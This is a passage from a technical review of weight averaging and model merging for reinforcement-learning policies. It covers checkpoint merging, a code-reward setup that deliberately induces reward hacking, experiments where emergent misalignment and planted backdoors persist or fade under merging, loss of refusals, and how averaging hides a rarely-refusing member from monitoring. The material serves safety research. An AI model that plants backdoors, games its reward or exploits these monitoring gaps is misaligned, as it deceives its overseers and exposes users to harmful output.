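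The finding more clearly implies that merging checkpoints of a single run should help mainly where the weights depart from a straight line. If they move in a line, the average of the checkpoints at steps 600 and 1,200 should be close to the checkpoint at step 900, which already exists. This fits the result of WARP's control, in which averaging four late checkpoints of one run brought no improvement.

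### Merged checkpoints as a teacher

*GTR-Turbo* merges checkpoints that differ only in training step, and its training was unstable enough for the merge to help. The model reads playing cards from an image and builds a formula equal to 24, one number or operator at a time, earning little reward until the formula is finished. After each update, the method saves a checkpoint, merges all the earlier ones, and uses the result as a teacher for the model in training.

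The merge follows a procedure called TIES, which tries to stop changes from cancelling one another:

1. In each checkpoint, keep only the largest changes to the weights and reset the rest.
2. For each weight, add up the positive and the negative changes across checkpoints, and choose the sign with the larger total.
3. Average only the changes that have that sign.

If three checkpoints changed a weight by +0.4, +0.3 and −0.1, a plain average gives +0.2 and TIES gives +0.35.

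The model can learn from the teacher by imitating its written reasoning, or through a penalty on the KL divergence between the model's own reasoning and the teacher's predictions. The imitation version completed 48.0% of the card games, and the KL version, which is close to WARP's moving reference, completed 53.5%. The earlier method GTR, which uses the paid model GPT-4o as an outside teacher, completed 44.5%.

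Reinforcement learning without a teacher ended at 3.5%, although a supervised version of the same base model had scored 22.0%, so ordinary training was evidently destroying the model's abilities. An average of past checkpoints lags behind the current one, but it also smooths out sudden losses, which can matter more in a run like this. The model that learned from the teacher scored 53.5%, but that result does not show how well the teacher itself would work as a finished policy.

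Yang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?*, also combine two checkpoints of one run, one more accurate and the other giving shorter answers, but they don't average them. They use a singular value decomposition to split the more accurate checkpoint's change to each weight matrix into directions, ranked by size. They keep the block formed by the largest directions and take everything else from the other checkpoint. The result lies off the line between the two checkpoints, so no weighted average of them could produce it.

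Combining the two checkpoints of a model with 1.5 billion weights raised average accuracy over nine mathematics benchmarks to 55.35%, from 53.26% and 51.71% for the separate checkpoints. On AIME24, the combined model scored 54.17%, compared with 50.83% for the best of 19 checkpoints from the run. Each score covers four attempts at 30 problems, so the difference is four correct answers out of 120. Yang and colleagues chose their rule for block size on the mathematics runs and applied it unchanged to a code model with 7 billion weights, so the code result is the cleaner test. The combined code model scored 83.7% on HumanEval+, compared with 82.8% for the best checkpoint, a difference of about six correct programs out of 656.

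### Trading correctness against efficiency in code

Separate runs come into play in the work of Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*. Their policies start from the same SFT checkpoint and train on the same programming problems, but with different rewards:

Rₖ(y) = 1 if program y passes every test with an input shorter than 10ᵏ characters, and 0 otherwise

Five policies use thresholds k from 2 to 6, and a sixth must pass all the tests. A brute-force program often passes the small tests but runs out of time on the large ones. A low threshold therefore rewards slow programs, which is a controlled form of reward hacking.

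Zheng and colleagues measured the effect by training a model of 32 billion weights three times with each of three rewards. They tested it on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of recent competition tasks, with all tests included. When the reward used only tests with inputs up to 1,000 characters, 17.3% of the model's programs for hard problems exceeded the time or memory limit and 37.5% were wrong. Using all tests in the reward roughly halved the share that exceeded a limit, to 8.7%, but raised the share that were wrong to 49.0%. Over the whole benchmark, the model solved 61.7% of problems with the first reward and 61.6% with the second.

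A program that runs out of time may also contain a bug, which could distort these counts. The researchers reran the failed programs with 100 times the time limit and had a language model judge those that still didn't finish. Between 5% and 32% were wrong rather than just slow, depending on the setting, and the trade-off remained.

They then mixed the weights of a loosely trained policy and a strictly trained one:

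θ_α = (1−α) · θ_loose + α · θ_strict

As α rose from 0 to 1, the share of hard problems solved barely changed, but the averaged policy gradually wrote fewer slow programs and more wrong ones. So there was practically no barrier between two large policies trained in separate reinforcement-learning runs with different rewards but the same starting weights. But the averaged policy was no more robust than the strict one, since it wrote more slow programs than the strict policy, though fewer than the loose one. Averaging a policy that exploits its reward with one that doesn't gives a policy that exploits it somewhat less.

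Values of α below 0 or above 1 extrapolate past one of the policies. If a weight is 0.2 in the loose policy and 0.3 in the strict one, α = 1.5 gives 0.35. In the main experiments, where the model could run Python while it worked, the share of problems solved stayed nearly flat from α = −0.5 to 1.5. Above 1, the resulting policies wrote fewer slow programs than the strict policy but more wrong ones. At more extreme values, many answers ran out of tokens before they produced a usable program. The stable range was narrower for a model with 7 billion weights.

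The programs also became faster. At α = 2, they ran 1.14 times as fast as the strict policy's on 141 problems that both policies solved (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 1.27), and 1.30 times as fast where the strict policy's programs took more than a second. But α = 2 is outside the range where the solve rate was flat, and the comparison leaves out every problem that the extrapolated policy no longer solved.

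This suggests that a developer could suppress a known flaw by training one policy with a reward that encourages it, then moving the weights of a better policy away from that policy's weights. The developer has to know the flaw well enough to build that reward. Moving the weights can also change other behaviour, as the rise in wrong programs shows. Extrapolation worked less well in a second experiment, where Zheng and colleagues trained one policy to succeed on a single attempt and another to succeed at least once in eight attempts. Mixtures of the two moved smoothly between these strengths, but α = −0.5 and α = 1.5 made the model worse at both.

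Some algebra helps to explain the smooth mixtures. The optimal policy under a KL penalty contains the factor exp(R/β). If the reward R is the average of the six rewards Rₖ, this factor splits into a product:

π*_avg ∝ ( π*₂ · π*₃ · π*₄ · π*₅ · π*₆ · π*_∞ )^(1/6)

With a KL penalty, the best policy for the averaged reward is the geometric mean of the six policies that are best for the individual rewards, normalised so that its probabilities sum to one. Averaging similar weights also approximates a geometric mean of the policies, so merging them should resemble training one policy on the average of their rewards. The policies that Zheng and colleagues trained on the averaged reward did fall on the same trade-off curve as the merged ones. The algebra is only a guide, because their training had no KL penalty.

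The solve rate can stay flat while the set of solved problems changes. Across all the mixtures and extrapolations, 24.4% of the 123 hard problems were solved at every α, 28.5% at none, and the rest at only some. Part of this variation is luck, because the researchers sampled ten programs per problem, and a policy with a 5% chance on each attempt succeeds at least once in 40% of such tests. But neighbouring values of α shared over 80% of their solved problems and distant ones only about 55%, a difference that chance alone would not produce. The best single policy solved 66 problems, and all of them together solved 88. Averaging did not combine these successes in one model, so a developer who wants to benefit from them has to run several policies and pick among their answers, as with a prediction ensemble.

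The two policies were also compatible when the researchers joined the early layers of one to the later layers of the other. These combined models had success rates between 32.8% and 37.4% on the hard problems. The weights had changed by similar amounts in almost every layer, but the middle half of the layers accounted for nearly all of the difference in behaviour. Exchanging 8 of the 64 layers produced about half of that difference.

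### Different starting weights in CHORUS

*CHORUS* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) merges policies with different starting weights. The policies write testbenches, programs that feed inputs to a chip design in a simulator. A good testbench exercises most of the design, so the reward is the share covered, as measured by the simulator, plus 1 for a valid run.

The three members all come from one pre-trained model, Qwen3-4B, and start from the checkpoints at the end of three successive stages of supervised fine-tuning. Each member then trains with reinforcement learning for 1,000 updates on the same designs, with the same reward and settings. This resembles the Baklava variant of WARM, with policies in place of reward models. The three checkpoints were up to nine points apart on the main benchmark before reinforcement learning and within 1.2 points afterwards.

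The benchmark has 83 designs, each with a coverage target. The table gives the mean coverage and the percentage of trials that met the target when the model could revise its testbench up to three times.

| Policy | Target met | Mean coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Started from SFT stage 0 | 85.8 | 95.8 |
| Started from SFT stage 1 | 84.6 | 95.8 |
| Started from SFT stage 2 | 85.5 | 95.9 |
| Plain average of the three | 86.7 | 94.9 |
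| DARE-TIES merge | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| Distillation with a reward test | 88.0 | 96.0 |
| Best policy chosen for each design | 90.8 | 97.2 |

The plain average beat the best member by 0.9 points. That is a difference of four trials out of 415, with five trials per design, and Zhang and colleagues trained each configuration only once. Mean coverage fell by about a point. The advantage was larger when only the first draft counted, where the average scored 79.5% and the policy from stage 2 scored 74.9%. The paper gives no other member's first-draft score. On a second benchmark of simpler designs, the average led the stage 2 policy by only 0.2 or 0.3 points. DARE-TIES, a variant of TIES that also drops some changes at random, scored from 77.6% to 86.0% depending on which checkpoint was used as the baseline for the changes.

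These results show that policies with modestly different starting weights can still work when averaged after reinforcement learning, but they don't show that the different starts helped. The paper doesn't include the right comparison, which would have been an average of three policies that all started from stage 2.

The members differed in what they could do. One design, an image filter, produces no useful output until it has received nine valid pixels in a row. The policy from stage 2 switched the "valid" signal off between pixels, which reset the count, and it failed all five trials. The policy from stage 0 passed all five, and so did the averaged policy. On a colour converter, the members passed 5, 4 and 0 trials, and the averaged policy passed 3, which is their mean. Averaging can therefore preserve the better policy's method fully on one design but only partly on another.

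The last row of the table overstates how much the members complement one another, because the same five trials are used both to choose each winner and to score it. If three identical policies each pass a design half the time, the best of the three will, on average, pass 68% of its five trials by luck alone.

Distillation, which trains one model on the predictions of others, did better than averaging. The policy from stage 2 was the student and the other two were teachers. For each training design, the student generated four testbenches and each teacher generated two, and the simulator scored them all. If the best teacher testbench scored higher than the student's best, the student learned from that teacher's predictions on the student's own text. Otherwise the method skipped the design. After 100 updates the student met the target in 88.0% of trials, compared with 85.1% after 100 more updates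 of ordinary reinforcement learning.

The reward test seems to matter, because the score was 86.3%, slightly below the plain average, when the student always learned from the better teacher, even on designs where the student had already done better. Distillation can choose a teacher for each design, while averaging applies one mixture to all of them. Distillation took about 25 GPU-hours, on top of about 100 for each of the three members. Averaging needed no further training, so a developer who already has the members can try it first with little compute. Distillation also does not need the members to have similar weights, which makes it a more natural choice for policies with separate pre-training, although Zhang and colleagues did not test that.

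### Control policies and the problem of two valid routes

In robot control, the average of two good actions can be a bad one, a difficulty separate from how networks store their functions. Suppose one policy avoids an obstacle straight ahead by steering 30 degrees to the left, and another avoids it by steering 30 degrees to the right. Averaging the two actions would send the robot straight into the obstacle.

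The same crash happens if one policy computes its steering angle as −30x and the other as 30x, where x is 1 when there is an obstacle, because averaging the weights gives a steering angle of 0. A prediction ensemble that averages the angles crashes too. Permutation matching can't help, because these two policies, unlike the two |x| networks, compute different functions.

Policies that output probabilities avoid part of the problem, but weight averaging can bring it back. Suppose one policy gives left, straight and right the probabilities 90%, 9% and 1%, and the other gives them 1%, 9% and 90%. The mean of the probabilities leaves "straight" at 9%. The geometric mean, which weight averaging approximates for similar models, works out as follows:

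| Action | Policy A | Policy B | Mean | Geometric mean, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 90% | 1% | 45.5% | 34% |
| Straight | 9% | 9% | 9% | 32% |
| Right | 1% | 90% | 45.5% | 34% |

The geometric mean favours actions that neither policy rules out. Here it favours an action that both policies rate as poor, and the chance of a crash rises from 9% to 32%.

The code experiments come closest to testing for this, since a brute-force program and an efficient one are two routes to the same answer. Zheng and colleagues saw no collapse between their policies, and the solve rate stayed nearly flat. One likely reason is that a language model reads what it has already written. Once it has begun one algorithm, both parents would probably continue with it, so they disagree only at a few early choices. A robot also sees the results of its earlier actions, but a network that outputs a steering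 angle directly can blend two routes when it has to choose. The image filter conflict in CHORUS was between a method that worked and one that didn't, so it doesn't test the case of two good routes.

*Merging Decision Transformers* (Lawson and Qureshi, 2023) describes an early attempt to merge control policies. A decision transformer treats control as sequence prediction. It predicts the next action from past observations and actions, together with a target total reward. The merged models had been trained on different locomotion tasks in the physics simulator MuJoCo. The aim was to produce one model that could handle several tasks without joint training, rather than to cancel the errors of policies for the same task.

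Lawson and Qureshi found that it mattered whether the members started from a common pre-trained model, as it does for image classifiers. Larger models and Fisher weighting were also important. Fisher information estimates how sensitive a model's predictions are to each weight, and the merge uses it to give more influence to the member that depends more on that weight:

θ̄ⱼ = (F₁ⱼ·θ₁ⱼ + F₂ⱼ·θ₂ⱼ) / (F₁ⱼ + F₂ⱼ)

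If a weight is 0.2 with importance 9 in one policy and 0.6 with importance 1 in the other, the merged weight is 0.24, compared with 0.4 for a plain average. This protects a skill that only one policy has. It would not solve the problem of two routes, where both policies depend heavily on the weights they disagree about. Lawson and Qureshi describe their work as a preliminary step, and it relies on common pre-training, so it does not support averaging control policies with unrelated starting weights.

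Another approach is to train the mixtures themselves. In *Learning a Subspace of Policies for Online Adaptation in Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Gaya, Soulier and Denoyer train two or more sets of weights together in one environment. During training the robot acts with random mixtures of them, so a mixture that drives into the obstacle earns a low reward and training corrects it. An extra term in the objective keeps the sets of weights from becoming identical. When the environment changes, such as when its physics is altered, the method tries several mixtures and keeps the one that performs best. The sets of weights share a task and a reward, and they mix well because they were trained to, an advantage that separately trained policies don't have.

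## Refusals, planted behaviours and shared flaws after averaging

The evidence for WARM, WARP and SALSA consists of rewards, win rates and benchmark scores. A policy can score well on all of these and still help with a dangerous request, so they don't show whether averaging makes a policy safer. Measuring that requires direct tests of refusals, misaligned answers or hidden triggers.

Suppose M policies start from the same weights, and fine-tuning moves one of them by a vector v that produces some bad behaviour. This change contributes only v/M to the average, so the behaviour should weaken. If fine-tuning moves all M policies by v, the average also moves by v, and the behaviour should survive. The p² formula for reward models suggests the same two outcomes.

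Both predictions also apply to good behaviour. If only one member has learned to refuse dangerous requests, averaging should weaken its refusals. The predictions are about weights, though, and halving the weight change behind a behaviour does not necessarily make the behaviour half as strong.

### Misalignment in one member or in both

The closest test of both predictions is in Zhou and Rodolà's *On Emergent Capabilities and Model Merging* (2026). They used models with emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on bad advice about one narrow subject also leads to misaligned answers on unrelated subjects. For each of two language models, they took one version fine-tuned on bad medical advice and another fine-tuned on risky financial advice. They then averaged the versions' LoRA adapters, which are compact sets of changes to a model whose original weights stay frozen. The members of each average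 therefore shared the same underlying model.

They merged the medical version with the financial one and, separately, with an adapter trained on a harmless task. The table shows what percentage of the broad misalignment remained as the partner's share grew. When the partner was the misaligned financial version, 100% means the level expected from interpolating between the two parents.

| Model | Partner | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
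|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | Misaligned | 89 | 91 | 83 | 96 | 95 | 96 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Benign | 78 | 62 | 37 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Misaligned | 92 | 86 | 88 | 83 | 92 | 91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Benign | 77 | 45 | 19 | 5 | 1 | 0 |

Both predictions held. The two misaligned versions had learned different bad advice, but averaging them preserved their shared broad misalignment at every mixing ratio. When a misaligned version was averaged with a benign one, broad misalignment fell much faster than the misaligned version's share of the mix. An equal mix kept half of the medical adapter's changes but showed almost no broad misalignment.

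By this measure, one misaligned policy in an average of five should do little harm, since its share is only 20%. But Zhou and Rodolà scaled the benign adapter to the same size as the misaligned one. Without that scaling, a policy whose weights have moved further than the others' has more influence on the average than its share suggests.

The partner model may not need to contribute any safe behaviour. In one test, diluting the medical Qwen version with a random adapter of matching size left 38% of its broad misalignment. Shortening a single model's task vector might therefore provide some of the same benefit.

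Averaging removed less of the bad advice itself than of the broad misalignment. With a benign partner at a share of 0.4, the medical Qwen version kept 37% of its misaligned medical answers but only 10% of its misaligned answers to general questions. The gap was statistically clear in 22 of 28 combinations of model version and share, and it was never clearly reversed. Zhou and Rodolà warn that "merging looks safer than it is", because a developer who tests only for broad misalignment may find none while the narrow harm remains.

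These models are a selected group. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in only 2 of 12 open models, with larger models more susceptible. The misalignment appeared late in fine-tuning, after the model had nearly finished learning the narrow task. Averaging a late checkpoint with earlier ones might therefore reduce it, though stopping early would be simpler.

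An average might acquire a behaviour that none of its members had. Zhou and Rodolà studied one such ability in activation oracles, which are models trained to answer questions about another model's internal activations. An oracle trained on two tasks together recovered 23.7% of the secret words that other models had been trained to conceal. Oracles trained on one task each recovered at most 9.5%, and every merge of the two recovered between 6.2% and 12.6%, so merging did not reproduce the effect of joint training. This is mildly reassuring about the risk of merging skills into a harmful combination, but the result covers only one ability.

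### Backdoors planted in the members

A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, so ordinary tests miss it. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) tested whether plain weight averaging removes backdoors. They fine-tuned copies of BERT to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and planted a different kind of backdoor in each of five copies. Each trigger made the classifier label a review negative.

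The table gives the attack success rate, the percentage of altered reviews that received the attacker's label.

| Trigger | Backdoored model | Averaged with one clean model | Five backdoored models averaged | Five backdoored and one clean | Clean model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare words | 100.0 | 59.3 | 17.3 | 12.7 | 8.6 |
| Inserted sentence | 100.0 | 34.7 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.8 |
| Sentence structure | 95.7 | 38.5 | 20.6 | 19.2 | 16.8 |
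| Synonyms | 97.9 | 66.1 | 37.2 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| Words tied to a label | 81.5 | 58.0 | 48.6 | 47.5 | 41.4 |

The last column matters because a clean classifier also misclassifies some of the altered text. On average, the backdoored models were 76.6 percentage points above the clean model, while the model made by averaging all six was only 4.7 points above it. Averaging only the five backdoored models also removed most of the planted behaviour, because each backdoor was present in just one model and the other four diluted it.

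Merging reduced the mean attack success rate from 95.0% to 23.1%, but accuracy on ordinary reviews barely changed. It averaged 92.4% for the backdoored models and was 92.9% after merging. A developer who judged safety by accuracy would therefore have rated the models about equally.

Averaging with a single clean model is not always enough to remove a planted behaviour. An equal mix nearly eliminated broad misalignment in the experiment by Zhou and Rodolà, but left a mean attack success rate of 51% in the film-review test. When the clean model was trained on IMDB reviews instead of the backdoored model's dataset, the rare-word backdoor still worked 99.5% of the time. Adding two more clean models, trained on Yelp and Amazon reviews, reduced this to 13.1%.

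Training length also mattered. When a model backdoored over nine passes through the data was averaged with a clean model trained for three, the backdoor still had a success rate of 67.3%, significantly higher than in other combinations. The longer-trained model had probably moved further from the shared starting weights, which would give it more influence on the average. But when Arora and colleagues averaged all six models, with training lengths varied at random, the backdoors remained weak.

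They also tested a less controlled mix of members by merging a backdoored model with each of the 28 possible pairs of eight sentiment classifiers published by other people. Attack success fell sharply. The published models all descended from BERT, but their new output layers had presumably started from different random values, so the defence evidently doesn't require members from one carefully matched set of runs.

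For policies, the most relevant tests used instruction-tuned language models. In these tests, averaging with one clean model was enough to suppress the planted behaviour. In one, a trigger phrase biased the model towards positive judgements. Averaging lowered the trigger's success rate from 92% to 18%, compared with 15% for the clean model. In another, a trigger made the model produce a chosen piece of harmful text, and averaging lowered the success rate from 98.5% to 2.0%. The averaged model's scores on ordinary benchmarks were between those of the two original models.

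None of these experiments averaged models that all had the same backdoor. If an attacker planted one in the common pre-trained model, every model fine-tuned from it could inherit the backdoor, and a plain average would probably keep it. Arora and colleagues describe an existing attack of this kind whose backdoor survives fine-tuning on clean data. They weakened it by averaging, but only by including models that lacked it. So averaging the descendants of one model mainly protects against flaws introduced after their training diverged.

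An attacker can also build a member whose hidden trigger controls the merged model, according to *Backdoor Vectors* (2025).

### Removing a shared backdoor by reordering units

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Circumventing Backdoor Space via Weight Symmetry*, found a way to remove a backdoor that both ends of a path share. Their defence starts with a single compromised image model and needs a small set of clean training examples, but no clean second model.

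1. Copy the model and reorder the copy's hidden units so that they match the original's as badly as possible. The copy still computes the same function, backdoor included, but a barrier now separates the two sets of weights.
2. Train a curved path between the two models on the clean examples, and take a model from a point along it.
3. Reorder that model's units to match the original's again, train a second curve between the two, and take a point on this curve.
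4. Fine-tune the result slightly and repeat, for three rounds in the main experiments.

The curve has the form

γ(t) = (1−t)²·θ_A + 2t(1−t)·θ_mid + t²·θ_B

where θ_A and θ_B are the two ends and θ_mid is a third set of weights that training adjusts. Peng and colleagues use t = 0.4, which gives the three sets shares of 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16. Nearly half of the result therefore comes from newly trained weights, so this is not a plain average.

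The barrier that hinders most attempts at averaging is useful for removing a backdoor. A straight average across it would tend to ruin the backdoor along with ordinary classification. Training the path on clean examples restores the classification but provides no training signal for relearning the trigger.

An earlier defence trained a curve between the compromised model and a slightly fine-tuned copy in the same basin, with no barrier between them. For one trigger that blends a pattern into CIFAR-10 images, the attack still succeeded 99.0% of the time after this defence, compared with 10.5% after Peng and colleagues' method. The second prediction therefore needs a condition. A shared flaw should survive if the members lie in the same basin, but it can disappear on a retrained path that crosses a barrier.

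The supporting theorem is weaker than the experiments. It shows that reordering raises an upper bound on the loss for triggered inputs along the curve, but a higher bound doesn't guarantee a higher loss.

In the experiments, the method brought every attack's success rate below 15% on the three supervised image benchmarks, but it also reduced accuracy. On a 100-class version of ImageNet, it lowered the blended-pattern attack's success rate from 94.3% to 12.6% and ordinary accuracy from 84.4% to 76.6%. Peng and colleagues tested only image models. For a language-model policy, the clean examples would also have to cover refusals, or the method might remove those along with the backdoor. *Fusing Pruned and Backdoored Models* describes another defence, which uses no data and fuses a compromised model with a pruned version of itself.

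### Refusals as a behaviour that one member may lack

Developers often merge a chat model with a specialist in medicine or mathematics. If the specialist had no safety training, or lost its effects during fine-tuning, refusal is a behaviour that only the chat model has. The first prediction then implies that merging will reduce safety.

In *Model Merging and Safety Alignment*, Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues (2024) tested several popular ways of merging language models and found that the methods passed on misalignment as well as specialist skill. To prevent this, they generated examples of safe behaviour and of the specialist tasks, and used both to choose each model's share of the mix. Suppose, as an invented example, that an equal mix refuses 60% of harmful requests, while a 70:30 mix in favour of the chat model refuses 90% but loses one point of medical accuracy. A developer who selects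 on medical accuracy alone will choose the equal mix.

Merging can dilute a behaviour that only one member has learned, whether that behaviour is misalignment acquired in fine-tuning or refusal. This could reconcile the apparent contradiction between the paper's subtitle, "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch", and the finding that a benign partner can remove misalignment.

*Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) measured this dilution by averaging the weights of instruction-tuned Gemma-3-12B and Qwen-2.5-7B with those of their base models. Safety scores on ToxiGen, a test of toxic text, fell towards the base models' level of roughly 43% to 60%. Scores for hazardous knowledge stayed fairly flat, at 60% to 62% for Qwen, so the merged models retained hazardous knowledge but had weaker safeguards. WARP also moves policies back towards their starting weights, which could remove refusals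 learned during reinforcement learning. However, it starts from an SFT model, which may already refuse.

The same paper argues that any mixture of a base model and its instruction-tuned version must be at least as safe as the base. Averaging the weights doesn't guarantee this, since a mixture can be worse than both models. The claim may hold for models this closely related, but a developer would have to test it.

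Averaging can also repair lost refusals when a safe member is available. *SafeMERGE* starts from the observation that even harmless fine-tuning data can erode a model's safety training. An early repair, from *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, adds a safety vector to the fine-tuned weights:

θ_repaired = θ_tuned + δ_safe

Here δ_safe is a weight change associated with safe behaviour. SafeMERGE merges only the layers of the fine-tuned model that have moved away from safe behaviour, as judged by cosine similarity. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues report in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* that simple interpolation between the weight changes for specialist knowledge and for alignment made specialist models safer while preserving their usefulness.

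These repairs work by adding a behaviour known to be good, not by cancelling the independent errors of several policies, so they are poor evidence that averaging several ordinary RLHF policies would improve refusals. Repair also has side effects. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that aggressively removing bias through weight arithmetic frequently harms fluency and task performance, and that the same arithmetic can remove safety training.

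Yu and Choi (2025), in *Parameter-Efficient Checkpoint Merging via Metrics-Weighted Averaging*, come closer to ordinary averaging. They trained a small Gemma model on preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness, then merged checkpoints from that one run. Their best merge improved a combined score for toxicity and truthfulness by 0.99% over the final checkpoint. They searched many merges using the same benchmarks, so part of the gain may come from selection.

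There appears to be no comparable test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. If the preference data reward sycophancy, every member will probably learn it, and averaging will leave it in place according to the second prediction.

### What monitoring loses

Averaging policies, like averaging reward models, discards the disagreement among the members. If four policies in an ensemble refuse a request and the fifth complies, a developer has a reason to block the answer or ask a person to review it.

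Suppose five policies refuse a certain harmful request with probabilities of 99%, 98%, 98%, 97% and 5%. If their weights are similar, averaging the weights roughly averages the log-odds of refusing, which here gives a policy that refuses about 93% of the time. A tester who sends the request once will probably see a refusal and not try it again, but a user who makes 20 independent attempts has about a 77% chance of getting at least one harmful answer. Testing the five policies separately would have shown that one of them rarely refuses.

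Disagreement among an ensemble's members reveals only flaws that they don't all share, and averaging their weights weakens those same flaws. Replacing the ensemble with its average therefore weakens such a flaw but removes a chance to detect it. Neither method helps with a flaw that all the members share, such as the preference for lists that Eisenstein and colleagues found.

This is an inference from how the two methods work. It is unclear how many unsafe answers comparing the members would catch that testing the averaged policy would miss. An output filter may miss them too. *AlignMerge* (2025) describes cases in which plain merging produced borderline answers to harmful prompts. A toxicity classifier often scored these answers below its threshold, although other measures showed that the model had drifted from its safety-trained parent.

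A developer can recover some of the signal by keeping the members and running them all once on a fixed set of test prompts before merging. The prompts should cover each member's own training domain, because the narrow harm in the medical and financial models outlasted the broad misalignment that would have revealed it. These tests won't expose a backdoor whose trigger is missing from the prompts. Running one member alongside the average in deployment would allow some comparison on real requests, but would take about twice the compute of running the average alone.

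## Conditions under which the averaged model keeps its abilities

Most studies that vary one condition at a time merge "experts", which are language models fine-tuned from one base model on different tasks. Each skill is strong in only one expert, so averaging dilutes it. Policies trained on the same prompts and reward should lose less ability than these studies suggest. Shared pre-training is the most basic condition, because weight averages of separately pre-trained language models score close to chance, and a loss barrier remains between the models even after their units and axes are matched.

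### Base model, size and number of members

Yadav, Vu and colleagues (2024), in *What Matters for Model Merging at Scale?*, made 384 merges from Google's PaLM-2 models. They fine-tuned one expert for each of eight kinds of task, such as summarisation and sentiment analysis, and merged two, four, six or eight experts at a time. Some experts started from the plain pre-trained model and others from an instruction-tuned version, which had learned to follow instructions on other tasks. A score of 1 means that the merged model matches each expert on that expert's own task. Plain averaging gave these scores:

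| Weights | Pre-trained base, 2 members | Pre-trained base, 8 members | Instruction-tuned base, 2 members | Instruction-tuned base, 8 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 8 billion | 0.66 | 0.32 | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| 24 billion | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| 64 billion | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0.93 |

The choice of base model affected the average's score most. Averages of eight models scored 0.83 with the smallest instruction-tuned base and 0.67 with the largest plain base. Policies usually start from an SFT model, so they belong with the instruction-tuned bases.

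Part of that advantage may come less from averaging than from the base model. An average of eight experts keeps an eighth of each expert's change, so its score depends heavily on what the base model could already do. An instruction-tuned model can do much of a new task before any fine-tuning. The results tables don't include the unmerged base model's scores on these tasks, which would have helped to show how much it contributed.

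Larger models generally merged better, but the eight-member average at 24 billion weights is an exception. Task arithmetic, applied to the same instruction-tuned experts, scored 0.92 instead of 0.77. It adds up the task vectors τ and multiplies the sum by a factor λ:

θ = θ_base + λ · (τ₁ + … + τ_M)

Plain averaging is the special case λ = 1/M, so the gap between 0.77 and 0.92 comes entirely from the length of the combined change, not its direction. WARP's spherical merge deals with the same problem by keeping the task vector at full length. At 64 billion weights, all four methods tested scored 0.93 with eight instruction-tuned members, so the choice of method no longer mattered. A single model trained on all the tasks together scored 0.99, so merging still lowered the score.

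Yadav and colleagues also tested tasks that no expert had trained on, where a score of 1 means doing as well as the base model. At 64 billion weights, the average of eight instruction-tuned experts scored 1.09, above the jointly trained model's 1.05. But with the pre-trained base at 24 billion weights, the average of eight experts scored 0.83, so it had lost some of the base model's general abilities. This result contradicts the researchers' conclusion that merging consistently improves generalisation.

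*Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that larger models are easier to merge. Merges of nine experts had a mean loss of 0.739 at 0.5 billion weights and 0.430 at 32 billion. This is weak evidence by itself, because larger models also have a lower loss before merging. The paper also finds that merging five experts gives 85% of the possible improvement and merging six gives 90%. In Yadav and colleagues' PaLM-2 experiments, by contrast, adding experts usually lowered the score on the experts' own tasks. The two findings may be compatible, because Yadav and colleagues test each merge on the tasks of the experts in it, so each added expert also makes the test broader.

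### Length of training and learning rate

Merging more accurate models doesn't always produce a more accurate merged model. In *From Memorization to Parameter Interference*, Horoi, Wolf and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned T5-Base on seven language tasks for between 2 and 2,048 steps and merged the seven experts from each length, with three random seeds. Between 256 and 2,048 steps, the experts' mean accuracy rose from 78.2% to 81.9%. Over the same range, the merged model's accuracy fell by 3.7 points with task arithmetic and by 4.5 with TIES, which trims small changes and resolves sign conflicts. Accuracy didn't fall with plain averaging, which reached 65.2% after 1,024 steps and stayed there, though it did worse than the other methods overall.

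Horoi and colleagues attribute the losses to memorisation. Late in fine-tuning, a few difficult examples dominate the updates, and merging mostly destroys what the experts learned from them. T5 models of up to 3 billion weights declined in the same way when merged by task arithmetic. Longer training did even more harm when the experts were LoRA adapters.

In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) found nearly the opposite. They trained LoRA experts for mathematics, code, instruction-following, multilingual tasks and safety, using Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8 to 4 billion parameters. They trained some of these experts for five times as long as it took to reach the lowest validation loss.

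| Merging method | T5, all weights fine-tuned | Qwen 3.5, LoRA adapters |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | No decline with longer training | Loses 14 to 23 points by the longest training |
| TIES | Loses 4.5 points between 256 and 2,048 steps | Gains 2.5 to 8.7 points from training past the validation optimum |

Adapters could explain the disagreement about plain averaging, but the results for TIES are harder to reconcile. Kozodoi and colleagues give two possible reasons for the difference: their models are larger, and their adapters have a higher rank (16 instead of 8), which lets an adapter make more complicated changes. *Model Merging* (2026) reports a third outcome, in which experts trained to convergence merged no better than experts trained for a single pass over the data.

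Training the experts for longer can raise or lower the merged model's refusal rate, so any general rule would be unreliable. In the Qwen experiments, only one of the five experts had safety training. With 4 billion weights, the plain average refused 25.5% of harmful requests when the experts stopped at their validation optimum and 6.0% when they trained five times as long. The refusal rate with TIES rose from 53.5% to 68.5% when the experts trained three times as long. Kozodoi and colleagues conclude that TIES preserves refusals best with overtrained experts, but with 2 billion weights its refusal rate fell from 36.0% to 16.5% over the same range.

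*Model Merging* offers an explanation based on gradients. Suppose that each member takes K steps of ordinary gradient descent on its own loss, with learning rate η. If g is the gradient at the shared starting point and H is the matrix of curvatures there, the member's task vector is approximately

τ ≈ −Kη·g + ½K(K−1)η²·H·g

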